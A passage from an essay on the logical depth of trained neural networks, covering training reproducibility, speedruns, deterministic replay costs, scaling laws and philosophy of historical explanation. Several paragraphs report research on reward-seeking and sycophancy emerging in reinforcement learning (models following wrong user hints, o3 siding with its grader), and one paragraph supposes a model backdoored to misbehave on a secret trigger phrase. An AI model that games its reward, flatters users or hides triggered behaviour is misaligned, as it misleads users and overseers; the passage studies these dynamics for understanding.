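The experiments also show how far the estimates can be from the definition. The definition allows any program within the time limit, including an ordinary simulator of Rule 54. The test data had 100 million final cells, so simulating 48 steps takes about 5 billion cell updates. Running a network with 1,000 weights over the same cells takes about 200 billion FLOPs. The simulator is short, exact and faster than any of the networks, so the true epiplexity at these time limits is tiny for all three rules. Finzi and colleagues expect the restriction to trained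 transformers to cause only minor errors in most cases, but here it determines the result. The experiments measure what transformers learn by gradient descent, not epiplexity as defined.

### Later uses and criticisms

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. A risk model can learn from a simulator of financial crises, even though the simulator is a fixed program, because the model receives only the simulated prices and must infer their patterns. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse, as the epiplexity of Rule 54's output would for a network given the rule.

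*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for two different quantities. One is the description length that Finzi and colleagues defined, and the other is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. Epiplexity figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

According to *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), epiplexity is a static measure of how much structure is available in principle, and it leaves out the resources irreversibly used to learn that structure. The criticism is partly fair. The time limit in the practical estimates covers the training run, but it only caps the computation, and the result is a number of bits. Two data sets can have the same epiplexity even if one takes far longer to learn, whereas logical depth would count the steps.

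Others have tried to train networks to increase epiplexity. Neither code is fast enough for this, because training needs a signal for every batch. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a faster approximation that rewards a network for spreading information evenly over many directions in its output. They proved that two networks can get the same score even if classification is perfect using one network's output and no better than guessing using the other's.

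In their experiments on ImageNet photographs, the score also did not track how useful the output was. One version of the method spread information almost perfectly evenly and reached 7.0% accuracy when a simple classifier used its output. Another version, trained with a different objective, produced output that was far easier to predict from parts of the photographs but reached only 3.3%. Both figures are low because the training runs were short. Finzi and colleagues had warned that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

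## Whether the training run can be repeated or shortened

Nobody has been able to rule out a faster program of about the same length for a real network, so the evidence on depth comes mostly from how much training people have managed to skip or speed up. Whether a run can be repeated also matters, because a recipe that gives different weights each time doesn't specify any one network.

### Total operations and the longest chain

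Spreading a training run over more processors shortens the run but does not reduce the number of operations, and Bennett's measure counts operations on a single machine. The number of operations that must run one after another is a separate quantity, which more hardware does not reduce.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that trained on 400 billion tokens, at 4.72 million tokens per step. The run therefore took about 85,000 steps and, by the 6ND rule, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Most of the operations within a step don't depend on one another. The longest chain of dependent operations in a step goes forward through the model's 24 layers and back again. If each layer needs 250 successive operations in each direction, which is only a guess, the longest chain in the whole run has about a billion operations, trillions of times fewer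 than the total.

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) conjecture in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* that most real-world data and problems have a large "non-parallelizable logical depth", meaning that their shortest descriptions take long to run even on many computers at once. They connect this to whether P equals NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. That logarithm is about 30 for an input of a billion bits, and they argue that if P = NC, networks with far more than 30 layers should do little better than networks with 30. They take the improvements still seen in networks with over 1,200 layers as strong evidence that P and NC differ.

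This inference is weak. A power of the logarithm could also be 30² = 900 or 30³ = 27,000, and a polynomial number of processors may far exceed the number of neurons in any network. The conjecture is also about the data, not the training. If it is true, it supports the idea that human text is deep, but it doesn't imply that a network needs 85,000 gradient steps. Hoang and Guerraoui warn that a long sequential process doesn't always produce deep data.

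Larger batches can reduce the number of steps only up to a point. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the random error in the gradient. Once that error is small, more examples hardly change the step, and even a perfect gradient gives the best direction only near the current weights. The useful batch size seems to grow with the model. In nanochat, a small open training project, a batch of 0.5 million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model trained faster with 1 million, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify. A run with larger batches also ends in different weights, so it doesn't produce the same network in fewer steps.

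### How far people have shortened training

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven research at the company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Training was then 35 times faster than in early 2024. Some of the improvements, such as a better rule for turning gradients into weight updates, reduce the amount of training the network needs. Others, such as using 8-bit numbers in the last layer, only make the arithmetic faster.

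The number of successive steps is harder to reduce. In another track of the contest, the score is the number of steps, and competitors may change little except the update rule, the schedules and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that worked on this for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 processor-hours, and the record fell 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This suggests that small adjustments to the update rule won't reduce the number of steps much, but it doesn't show that 2,930 is close to a limit.

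The cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that it fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year, due to both cheaper hardware and better methods.

Each of these faster runs trains a different network to the same score instead of reproducing an earlier one, so the speed-ups don't change the depth of any particular set of weights. They do matter if any network with the same score will do, because the relevant depth is then that of the easiest such network to compute. Even so, a factor of 600 is small, because training the student network that Qiu and colleagues described with their requential code took some ten billion times as many operations as copying its weights. Making such networks shallow would require a short program that writes out good weights without anything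 like a training run.

Some researchers have tried to predict later weights from earlier ones. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a language model already trained on text is trained further using rewards for its answers. They found that the change in each weight matrix is dominated by a rank-one part, which is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this part can be stored as 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to the paper's 2025 version, this part alone recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and changes almost linearly during training. Their method trains for a while and then extrapolates the rest, which is up to 2.5 times faster and keeps more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

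The time saved is modest, but the rank-one result matters more for relative depth. An approximate version of the trained model can be computed from the starting model with a short list of numbers and one quick addition, so it is shallow relative to the starting model at any significance level much above the length of that list. The argument doesn't cover the exact weights, because they also include the rest of the change.

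### Distilling from a finished model

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a finished one, the teacher. This can take far less computation than training the teacher did. If the teacher is already deep, the student can be deep too without breaking the slow growth law, which only limits what a fast process can do with shallow material. A program that produces the student this way from nothing must either contain the teacher's weights, which makes it long, or train the teacher first, which makes it slow. If the teacher's run took 10²⁵ operations and the distillation takes 10²², then under the law the student can be about as deep as the teacher, and at most slightly deeper.

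The student may also be much shallower than the teacher. A program that produces the student can contain a record of the outputs the student trained on instead of the teacher, and then it only has to repeat the distillation. For a student of AlphaZero, this record would probably be far longer than AlphaZero's own recipe of a few million bits. The fast program would then be too long to count toward the student's depth, and the student could still inherit the teacher's depth. A large language model's recipe, however, includes trillions of tokens of text, and the record of its outputs may be much shorter. In that case there is no reason to think the student is deeper than its own brief training run. The record would already contain results of the long computation that produced the teacher, much as the seed lists of the Atari networks contain the results of hours of search.

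### Why the same recipe can give different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

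A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units that work at the same time. *DASH* (2026) explains that the usual fast method has each unit add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change from run to run. The order also changes when engineers divide the model or the data among a different number of processors. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that software often chooses between several versions of an operation by timing them, and these versions sum in different orders.

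Changing the hardware can introduce other differences. Donaghy and colleagues found that a CPU, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different random sequences from the same seed. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and adds, while other hardware rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while other graphics chips keep them by default. The order of the training data can also depend on how many machines load it.

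Each difference is tiny, but they can grow from step to step. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that these differences alone can cause two runs of the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models. Coarser number formats are more sensitive to them. Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four processors instead of two and compared its predictions before any training. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed as with 16-bit numbers.

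Uncontrolled rounding lengthens the recipe, as the log of finished games did for AlphaZero. Suppose, for illustration, that timing affected the rounding of one weight in a thousand at each step of OPEN-1B's run. Recording which weights it affected would take about 18 million bits per step, or 1.6 trillion bits for the whole run. The final weights take only 26 billion bits at 16 bits each. If engineers fix the order of the sums, a short piece of code replaces the record.

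### What exact replay costs

Making a run repeatable on the same machines adds fairly little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, as long as the division of work stays the same. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* mentions DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model whose training system is deterministic from end to end. But the guarantee can be narrow. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used software library, covers only one release on one platform and stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

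Getting the same bits on different hardware takes much more computing time. OPEN-1B's software performs every sum in a fixed order and generates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. On six machines, training took 5.2 times as long as with ordinary optimised software, and on one machine it took 6.8 times as long. Those figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues chose because the factor was about 12 with 16-bit arithmetic.

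CertiSum computes sums exactly, without intermediate rounding, so they come out the same in any order and the order doesn't have to be fixed. This is practical because numbers in its 4-bit format have so few digits. In one experiment, the processor's ordinary 24-bit precision was enough for an exact sum in 99.2% of the results that Rhyner and colleagues examined. CertiSum uses a quick test to find cases where the fast result is certain to be exact, and slower exact arithmetic for the rest. At larger input sizes, training with CertiSum takes 12% to 60% longer than the same training without exact sums. Training states matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA processors, though the test lasted only 200 steps.

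An exact replay also needs a complete record of the run. For OPEN-1B, the seed and the lists of source files determine one fixed stream of text, regardless of the number of machines. Resuming in the middle requires the number of documents already taken from each source, the state of the random number generator and the unfinished stretch of text. The record must also include the code, the settings, the software versions and anything the engineers changed by hand. For reinforcement learning, it must include the model's sampled answers and their rewards, unless the replay can regenerate them exactly. Regenerating them is difficult because the answers often come from separate software, which adds numbers in its own order.

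On a single H100, one step of OPEN-1B's training run takes about 15 minutes, and the whole run would take about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore published a checkpoint every 100 steps so that many volunteers can each check a small part. The original run had to go through the stretches between checkpoints in order, but about 850 people could replay them at the same time. They would need the checkpoints, which together take up hundreds of times as much space as the final weights, so the shorter computation again requires a longer description.

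### Who can replay a run

Only the developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships, can repeat the training runs, if at all. Outsiders can't repeat the runs of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek either, because they get the finished weights but not the full training data. DeepSeek-V4's deterministic training system therefore lets only DeepSeek repeat the run. Projects such as OLMo, Apertus and Pythia also release their data and code. With enough computing power, outsiders can use these to train a similar model, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that rounding will give it slightly different weights. They present OPEN-1B as the first language model whose whole pretraining run anyone can check exactly.

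OPEN-1B's run used 48 H100 processors for 29.5 days, or 34,000 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, the rate implied by Karpathy's $73 run, it would cost about $100,000. Training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about what ordinary software achieved on a single machine in OPEN-1B's tests, repeating that training would take 26 million processor-hours and cost about $80 million. An overhead like OPEN-1B's would raise the cost to between $400 million and $540 million, while one like CertiSum's would add at most about $50 million.

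Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the leading developers don't publish what their current runs cost. Processor time may no longer be the only large expense. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. Anyone repeating such a run from its recipe would also need those environments, or a full log of the model's answers and rewards.

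### What can be forecast without a replay

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller runs, that predict the loss of a larger run from the size of the network and the amount of data. With the published constants for text that Finzi and colleagues used, a very large network trained on D tokens has a loss of

(1.49 × 10⁹ / D)^0.285

above the lowest achievable value, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This gives 0.30 nats for 100 billion tokens and 0.16 for a trillion. The calculation takes a moment, while the run it describes may take months. Such a shortcut doesn't make the weights shallow, because a vast number of different networks have the same loss.

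The forecast also depends on details that the formula leaves out. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a model with the same design and data trained with 16-bit arithmetic. The formula predicts that training on ten times as much text would lower the loss by less than this difference.

Forecasting behaviour is harder, but there is some theory for reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes how a trait spreads through a model's answers. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If s stays fixed for each answer, the average level of the trait changes by

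ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, and agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not depend on agreement at all. It is enough that agreeing answers earn more for some other reason.

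Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. The equation tracked the change closely. But computing ω requires the model after each update, so the equation can describe each step of a run but cannot replace the run. Researchers can measure in advance whether a trait correlates with reward in the model's current answers. In a simplified experiment with a fixed list of possible answers, that correlation determined whether the trait spread or declined.

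Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as working out what will earn reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model. If training is spread over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while reward-seeking can benefit from all of it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

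These forecasts concern the direction of a change, which may differ from one model to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference could come from the models, their training or the details of the test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but write that the field still lacks a principled way to predict from an agent's training history how it will behave in new situations.

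## What depth implies for explaining a model by its history

For most trained networks, the only known ways to get the exact weights are to store them or to carry out a long training run. But a good explanation of what a network does may not need to include the run. Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades about when the past belongs in an explanation, mostly of wars, species and institutions, and many of their distinctions also apply to networks.

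### Explanation by stages

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument showing that an event was to be expected. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who turned some hot, soapy glasses upside down on a plate and saw bubbles come out from under the rims and later go back in. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the glass warmed it and shrank as the glass cooled. These facts and the gas laws together imply that the bubbles would come out and then go back in.

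Hempel called an explanation genetic if it presents something as the last stage of a development. (The word refers to genesis, not to genes.) A list of the year's events in order is not enough, because each stage has to lead to the next:

S₁ → S₂′ + D₂ → S₃′ + D₃ → … → Sₙ

Each arrow stands for general principles that make the next stage at least fairly probable. S₂′ is the part of the second stage that the first stage explains. D₂ consists of brute facts that the historian adds, unexplained, because the third stage depends on them.

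Hempel's example, from the historian Arnold Toynbee, is a maternity hospital that stood inside the naval arsenal of Alexandria in 1839. Egypt's governor wanted warships and hired Western experts to train local shipbuilders. The experts would not come without their families, and the families needed Western doctors, who used their spare time to open the hospital for the local population. Toynbee called the result inevitable. Hempel objected that it follows only if people with such motives generally act in such ways, which Toynbee took for granted. According to the National Academies' *Ernest Nagel*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel also counted genetic explanation among the four main patterns of explanation in science, and Hempel regarded Nagel's account as basically the same as his own.

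A training run fits this scheme better than most of human history does. The stages are the successive weights, the brute facts are the batches of data, and each arrow is an exact formula:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient on batch t. (Real update rules are more complicated but just as explicit.)

Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) argue in *Historicity and explanation* that a historical explanation also needs a central subject that persists through the events. In their counterexample, Ada catches a train, her shopping bag reminds Benson that he needs groceries, and Cecilia sees Benson take some apples and buys some too. Each event helps to cause the next, but the story has no direction. A history of the Hawaiian Islands has a direction because it follows a single archipelago as the Pacific plate moves over a hot spot in the Earth's mantle. In a training run,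 the central subject is the network, which researchers can follow from checkpoint to checkpoint.

People usually recognise the direction of a history only afterwards. Ereshefsky and Turner point out that a chronicler in 1914 could not have reported that World War I had just begun. Similarly, an engineer watching the loss fall can't tell which batch has started a lasting behaviour in the model, so it makes sense to save checkpoints before anyone knows which ones will matter.

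### Proximate causes and robust outcomes

The biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. What he called the proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to leave, and the cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve there in winter, and that warblers had evolved genes that respond to such signals. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler had no such genes and stayed. Mayr held that a complete understanding requires both kinds of cause, and that many heated arguments in biology had come from confusing them. For a network's answer, the proximate causes are the prompt and the weights, and the ultimate causes lie in training.

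Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, object that proximate and ultimate causes are often hard to separate. Peacocks' tails evolve because of peahens' preferences, which evolve in response to the tails. Earthworms change the soil, and the changed soil affects which earthworms survive. Similarly, in AlphaZero's self-play and in reinforcement learning generally, the network's behaviour at one stage produces the training data for the next. A history of such a run has to include how the network behaved during training.

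The distinction that the philosopher Kim Sterelny developed between actual-sequence and robust-process explanations matters more for depth. An actual-sequence explanation gives the events that led to an outcome, while a robust-process explanation shows why other events would have led to the same outcome. Brigandt's *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields* uses the chicken's forelimb as an example. Its actual sequence runs from fins to limbs, then from five digits to three. A robust-process explanation would identify an advantage of the three remaining digits that would have led selection to favour them whichever of the other two disappeared first.

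Logical depth is a property of one particular string, so it bears on the actual sequence of events that produced it. AlphaZero's exact weights depend on 44 million particular games, but its strength probably doesn't if nearly every run of the same method produces a strong player. A robust-process explanation of that strength can then leave out those games. The weights can therefore be deep even though some of the facts about them that people most want to explain have short explanations.

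Depth also bears on the philosopher John Beatty's view, discussed by Ereshefsky and Turner, that narrating events in a deterministic world is pointless if the reader knows its laws and starting conditions, because that reader could infer everything that happens. An exactly repeatable training run is deterministic in this sense. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that we need narratives because our knowledge is limited, whether or not the world is deterministic. Depth could extend their reply, since even a reader who knows all the laws and starting conditions may need a very long computation to infer the outcome. A reader who knows the whole recipe of OPEN-1B, a language model that anyone can retrain exactly, would still need about 4 × 10²¹ operations to infer its weights, as far as anyone knows.

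Historical explanation can also lead to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, but the daydream is no evidence for or against that structure. Likewise, unreliable websites in a model's training text don't make its answer false, and training a model to be honest doesn't guarantee that it is. People make a similar mistake when they infer a thing's function from its origin. In another of Ereshefsky and Turner's examples, insect wings may descend from the gills of aquatic crustaceans, but they are not for breathing. Origins can still be relevant evidence. If the training data contained the answers to an exam, the model's answers are just as correct, but its score no longer shows that it could have worked them out.

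### The case for studying how networks learn

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They base this on experience with artificial networks. Someone who received a finished network and knew nothing about learning could do little with it beyond its original task. If they also knew the learning rule, the layout and the loss, they could change them and make useful predictions about the result.

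They also doubt that anyone will find a summary of the brain like the one physics has for a gas, where temperature and pressure replace the positions of individual atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and keep traces from as far back as the animal's birth.

This is a good reason to study learning rules, but the code helps explain only why a network learns at all. The same hundred lines can train a network to recognise cats or tumours, depending on the images. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a form people would grasp as a whole.

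Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, makes a different case for looking at a model's history in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title refers to methods that examine a finished model without considering how it developed. She compares their results to the old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host. It was hard to see that the bird was being tricked without knowing how cuckoos evolved. Similarly, a pattern in a finished network could be a leftover from earlier in training, like the human tailbone in evolution, or a side effect of training that the network doesn't use.

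One of Saphra's examples is the finding that language models represent two words more similarly if the words are close in a sentence's grammatical structure. This might mean that the models have learned grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

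In another example, her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds. The finished models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. Some runs appeared stuck in a worse cluster, but they might just have been slower to reach the better one. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, though some others moved to the better one.

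The evidence from checkpoints was essential here because the question was about training. Finding out how one finished classifier handles a sentence may not require it. Saphra accepts in her essay that some claims need no history, just as people knew that eyes see long before Darwin, and that causal claims need experiments as well as observation. She made a stronger claim in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), that without understanding a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works", but her examples support the milder view in her essay.

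### Why the weights seem to make the past redundant

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend nearly the opposite approach. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, the finished network is the place to look, and there is a simple argument that nothing else could matter:

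y = f(w, x, r)

The output y depends only on the weights w, the input x and any random numbers r that the software uses to choose words. Anyone who has all three can compute the output without knowing about the training run. If a series of coin tosses happened to produce the same weights as training, the network would give the same answers. Laland and colleagues' diagram of Mayr's picture of biology shows the same structure. Given an animal's present genes and environment, earlier generations add no information about its present traits.

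The objection is correct about information, but it leaves out computing time. Knowing a model's training history can spare people a search they could never finish. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain phrase of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases. The weights determine how the model responds to each one, but nobody can try them all. Examining the weights may not reveal the phrase either, whereas reading the right line of the training data would.

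Running the network to predict an output is also a poor way to explain it. The calculation consists of billions of multiplications and additions, and listing them would be no more enlightening than listing gradient steps. An explanation based on either the training history or the trained network therefore needs to be shorter than the full computation.

A historical explanation can be very short when it concerns one broad tendency. In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, a small model ended up following almost every wrong hint. Most of the explanation is that the reward favoured correct answers, and agreeing with the user's hints usually produced them. A complete history of a recent language model would have to include its training text, which is much longer than its weights.

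An explanation based on training history can also cover many models at once. If a mistake in a data set causes a false belief, the same explanation may apply to every network trained on that data, even if the networks store the belief in different places. Different networks can also develop similar mechanisms, though, so a historical explanation doesn't always have this advantage over a mechanistic one.

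Finally, the two approaches suggest different changes. Mayr repeats an old example about tadpoles. Biologists used to explain the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, until someone found that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles makes their legs grow. An experimenter can use the proximate cause, but not the evolutionary one, to change a living tadpole. Likewise, knowing the mechanism may let engineers repair an existing network. But they can't edit the weights of a network that doesn't exist yet, so to make the next model different, they have to know what to change in the training.

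### A recipe is not yet an explanation

Suppose someone asks why the cell directly below the starting 1 in Rule 30 has the colour it has after 500,000 steps. "Because of the rule and the starting row" is true and complete, but the person still doesn't know why the cell isn't the other colour, or even which colour it is. A training recipe can be just as unhelpful, because it determines every weight but nobody can tell from reading it what most of them will be.

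For Hempel, an explanation is an argument that shows the event was to be expected. A recipe contains only the premises of such an argument, namely the data, the starting weights and the update rule. It may seem to qualify as an explanation because the trained weights follow from these premises, but nobody can expect these weights rather than others until someone has carried out the run.

Even a replay of training is an incomplete explanation. Hempel discusses a car engine that seizes up after an oil leak. The philosopher William Dray had argued that we understand this by following the steps: the oil drains away, friction heats the pistons and cylinder walls, and they expand until they lock. Hempel agreed that the steps add something because, he said, the laws behind them also explain why oil leaks in general make engines fail. A replay of 85,000 gradient steps reproduces the network but provides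 no such generalisation. It doesn't show which features of the recipe mattered or what would have happened without them.

A training recipe can still explain some of a model's behaviour. Anyone can predict that a language model trained only on French will write French, and scaling laws predict a model's loss before anyone trains it. Depth makes the exact weights hard to obtain, but many of the network's properties are much easier to predict.

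A single yes-or-no fact about a network cannot be deep. Let b be 1 if the network flatters its users and 0 if it doesn't. One of the two programs "print 1" and "print 0" outputs b immediately, and both are about as short as a program can be. So b is shallow, however long the training run was. It may still be hard to find, because someone has to know which program is right. Similarly, each bit of the halting sequence is trivial to print, but a long stretch of the sequence is deep. If predicting behaviour from training recipes requires doing the training runs, that will show up in the depth of a long list of answers or in the lack of a fast general method.

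### Explaining one difference

Hempel insists that an explanation must answer a definite question. Asking for an explanation of the aurora, for example, makes sense only if it is clear which of its features are meant. Similarly, there may be a manageable answer to why one network outputs "Sydney" when another outputs "Canberra", but there is none to why a network is the way it is.

Suppose two networks with 100 million weights train on the same 2 billion tokens, except for 1,000 sentences about the capital of Australia. In the first data set, 900 of the sentences name Canberra and 100 name Sydney. In the second, someone has altered 500 of the correct sentences, so 400 name Canberra and 600 name Sydney. Let q be the share that name Canberra and p the probability that the network gives to Canberra. The average loss on that word is

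L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. If the networks are flexible enough, train for long enough and learn about the capital only from these sentences, the first will give Canberra a probability of about 90% and the second about 40%, so the second will usually output Sydney.

This explanation uses one feature of the data and one general fact about the loss, and it doesn't require carrying out either run. Marking which of the 1,000 sentences changed takes at most 1,000 bits, while each network's weights take up 1.6 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The comparison leaves out everything the two runs share, such as how the networks learned English or what a capital is. The explanation takes that background for granted, so it would not help someone who wanted to know how the network can answer questions at all.

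A small difference between recipes doesn't guarantee a simple explanation of why the resulting models differ. Saphra's classifiers differed only in their random seeds, and a seed may take just 64 bits. But knowing that a run had a different seed hardly explains why it ended up in one cluster rather than another, since no known principle connects particular seeds to clusters. One classifier may even be deep relative to another and its recipe, if the only short way to specify it is to change the seed and train again.

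Ereshefsky and Turner describe the philosopher Eric Desjardins's view that history matters to an outcome when different past conditions would have changed its probability. Suppose 70 of 100 seeds lead to the better cluster with one data set, but only 40 of 100 with another. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the data set helps explain how often runs succeed, though not why a particular run failed. To measure such a difference, researchers have to retrain models with one thing changed.

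### Must interpretation cost as much as training?

The slow growth law limits how quickly a process can turn something shallow into something deep. An interpreter starts with the trained weights, which are already deep if trained networks are. The law therefore doesn't imply that interpreting a network completely must take at least as much computation as training it did.

Suppose a short program turns the weights w into an interpretation I in t steps. Leaving aside the significance levels, the law implies only that

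t ≥ depth(I) − depth(w)

If the interpretation is no deeper than the weights, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the law sets no minimum for t. For example, a copy of the weights is as deep as the original and takes seconds to make. Most interpretations are far shorter than the weights, and many could be shallow. A program of at most a page or so can quickly print a one-page summary of a network.

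Testing an interpretation can also take much less computation than training. Running OPEN-1B on a million texts of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of what its training took. That would be enough to check many claims about how the model behaves on such texts, but not how it behaves on every possible text.

Interpretation could still take a lot of computation if the interpretation is deep relative to the weights, meaning that every short program that produces it from the weights is slow. This doesn't follow from the weights being deep, so it would need a separate argument. Even if it were true, there would be no reason for the amount of computation to match that used in training. For example, suppose a full interpretation had to include the exact training recipe, and the only unknown part was a 64-bit seed. For a small model that trains in 20 minutes, trying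 every possible seed would take one processor about 700 trillion years.

Length is probably a more serious obstacle than computing time. Qiu and colleagues' shortest code for a network with 100 million weights takes up to 400 million bits. At eight bits per character, that is 50 million characters, or about a hundred novels. Unless a much shorter description exists, a complete account of even this small network would be more than most people could absorb. Faster computers would not shorten the text, though settling for a partial account would help.

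### What the weights preserve

An object can contain strong evidence that a long process produced it but very little about what happened during that process. This is why Bennett's and Mayr's claims about evolution are compatible, though they seem to conflict. For Bennett, a single DNA molecule is enough to show that a long evolution took place. Niche Construction's *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* quotes a 1980 passage in which Mayr wrote that working out how genes produce an organism's traits tells us "absolutely nothing" about the steps by which selection built up those genes. Similarly, AlphaZero's weights may show that it took something like 10²² operations to produce them without showing any of the games played in training.

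Training can erase even simple facts about the past. In the earlier example of a one-weight network that learns to turn 2 into 6, a learning rate of 0.05 means that each step replaces w with 0.6w + 1.2, so the distance from the correct value, 3, shrinks by 40%. Runs that start at 1 and −5 are initially 2 and 8 away from the correct value, but after 15 steps they are only about 0.001 and 0.004 away. If we store the weight to two decimal places, both files contain 3.00, and we can't tell from either file where its run began.

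Suppose the network had a second weight that never affected the loss. Its gradient would always be zero, so it would keep its starting value (unless the training recipe shrinks unused weights toward zero, as many do). In this example, starting values remain only where they don't affect the output. This resembles Saphra's worry about leftovers, since a trace of the past can be real but irrelevant to how the network works now.

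Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls an object cryptic if its shortest description is hard to find. Nobody seems to have tested whether trained weights are cryptic. They probably are if the recipe depends on a long, secure seed, because finding the exact recipe requires finding that seed. If the seed is short, the search may be easy. Engineers often choose small numbers such as 0 or 42, and if the rest of the recipe is known, trying the first thousand seeds on the 20-minute model would take two weeks.

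Even if a model were cryptic, some of its history could still be recovered. A model that recites a rare paragraph word for word has almost certainly trained on it, even if nobody can work out the order of the batches. Conversely, a recipe may be easy to find without showing which parts of the data caused a behaviour.

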